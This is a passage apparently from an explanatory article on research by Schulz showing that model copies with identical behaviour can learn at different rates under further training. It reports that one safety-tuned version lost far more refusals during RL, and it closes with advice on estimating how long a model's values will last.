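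Schulz removed differences of this kind by rescaling the parameters before the new task, and the advantage remained. In the first experiment, Schulz also predicted each copy's learning from its initial answers and from how a small parameter change would alter them. The method correctly predicted an advantage of roughly 3 to 5 points. When Schulz kept each copy's initial answers but gave both copies the original model's response to parameter changes, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. The advantage therefore came mostly from how parameter changes altered the copies' answers, rather than from their initial answers.

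A model that starts with a lower score can even learn faster. For two of the four answer sequences that Schulz tested, the faster learners began 2.4 and 0.9 points behind their twins and were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead after four updates. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, comparing the web and safety versions before RL would have given a developer no reason to expect that one would lose almost three times as many refusals as the other while learning to find common divisors.

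However, two models that respond differently to training don't necessarily have different values. The two tiny networks behave identically in every situation until someone trains them further, so by a behavioural definition they have the same values, but those values will last longer in one network than in the other. Schulz recommends estimating how long a model's values will last directly, with a short trial of further training or a forecast from the model's parameters.
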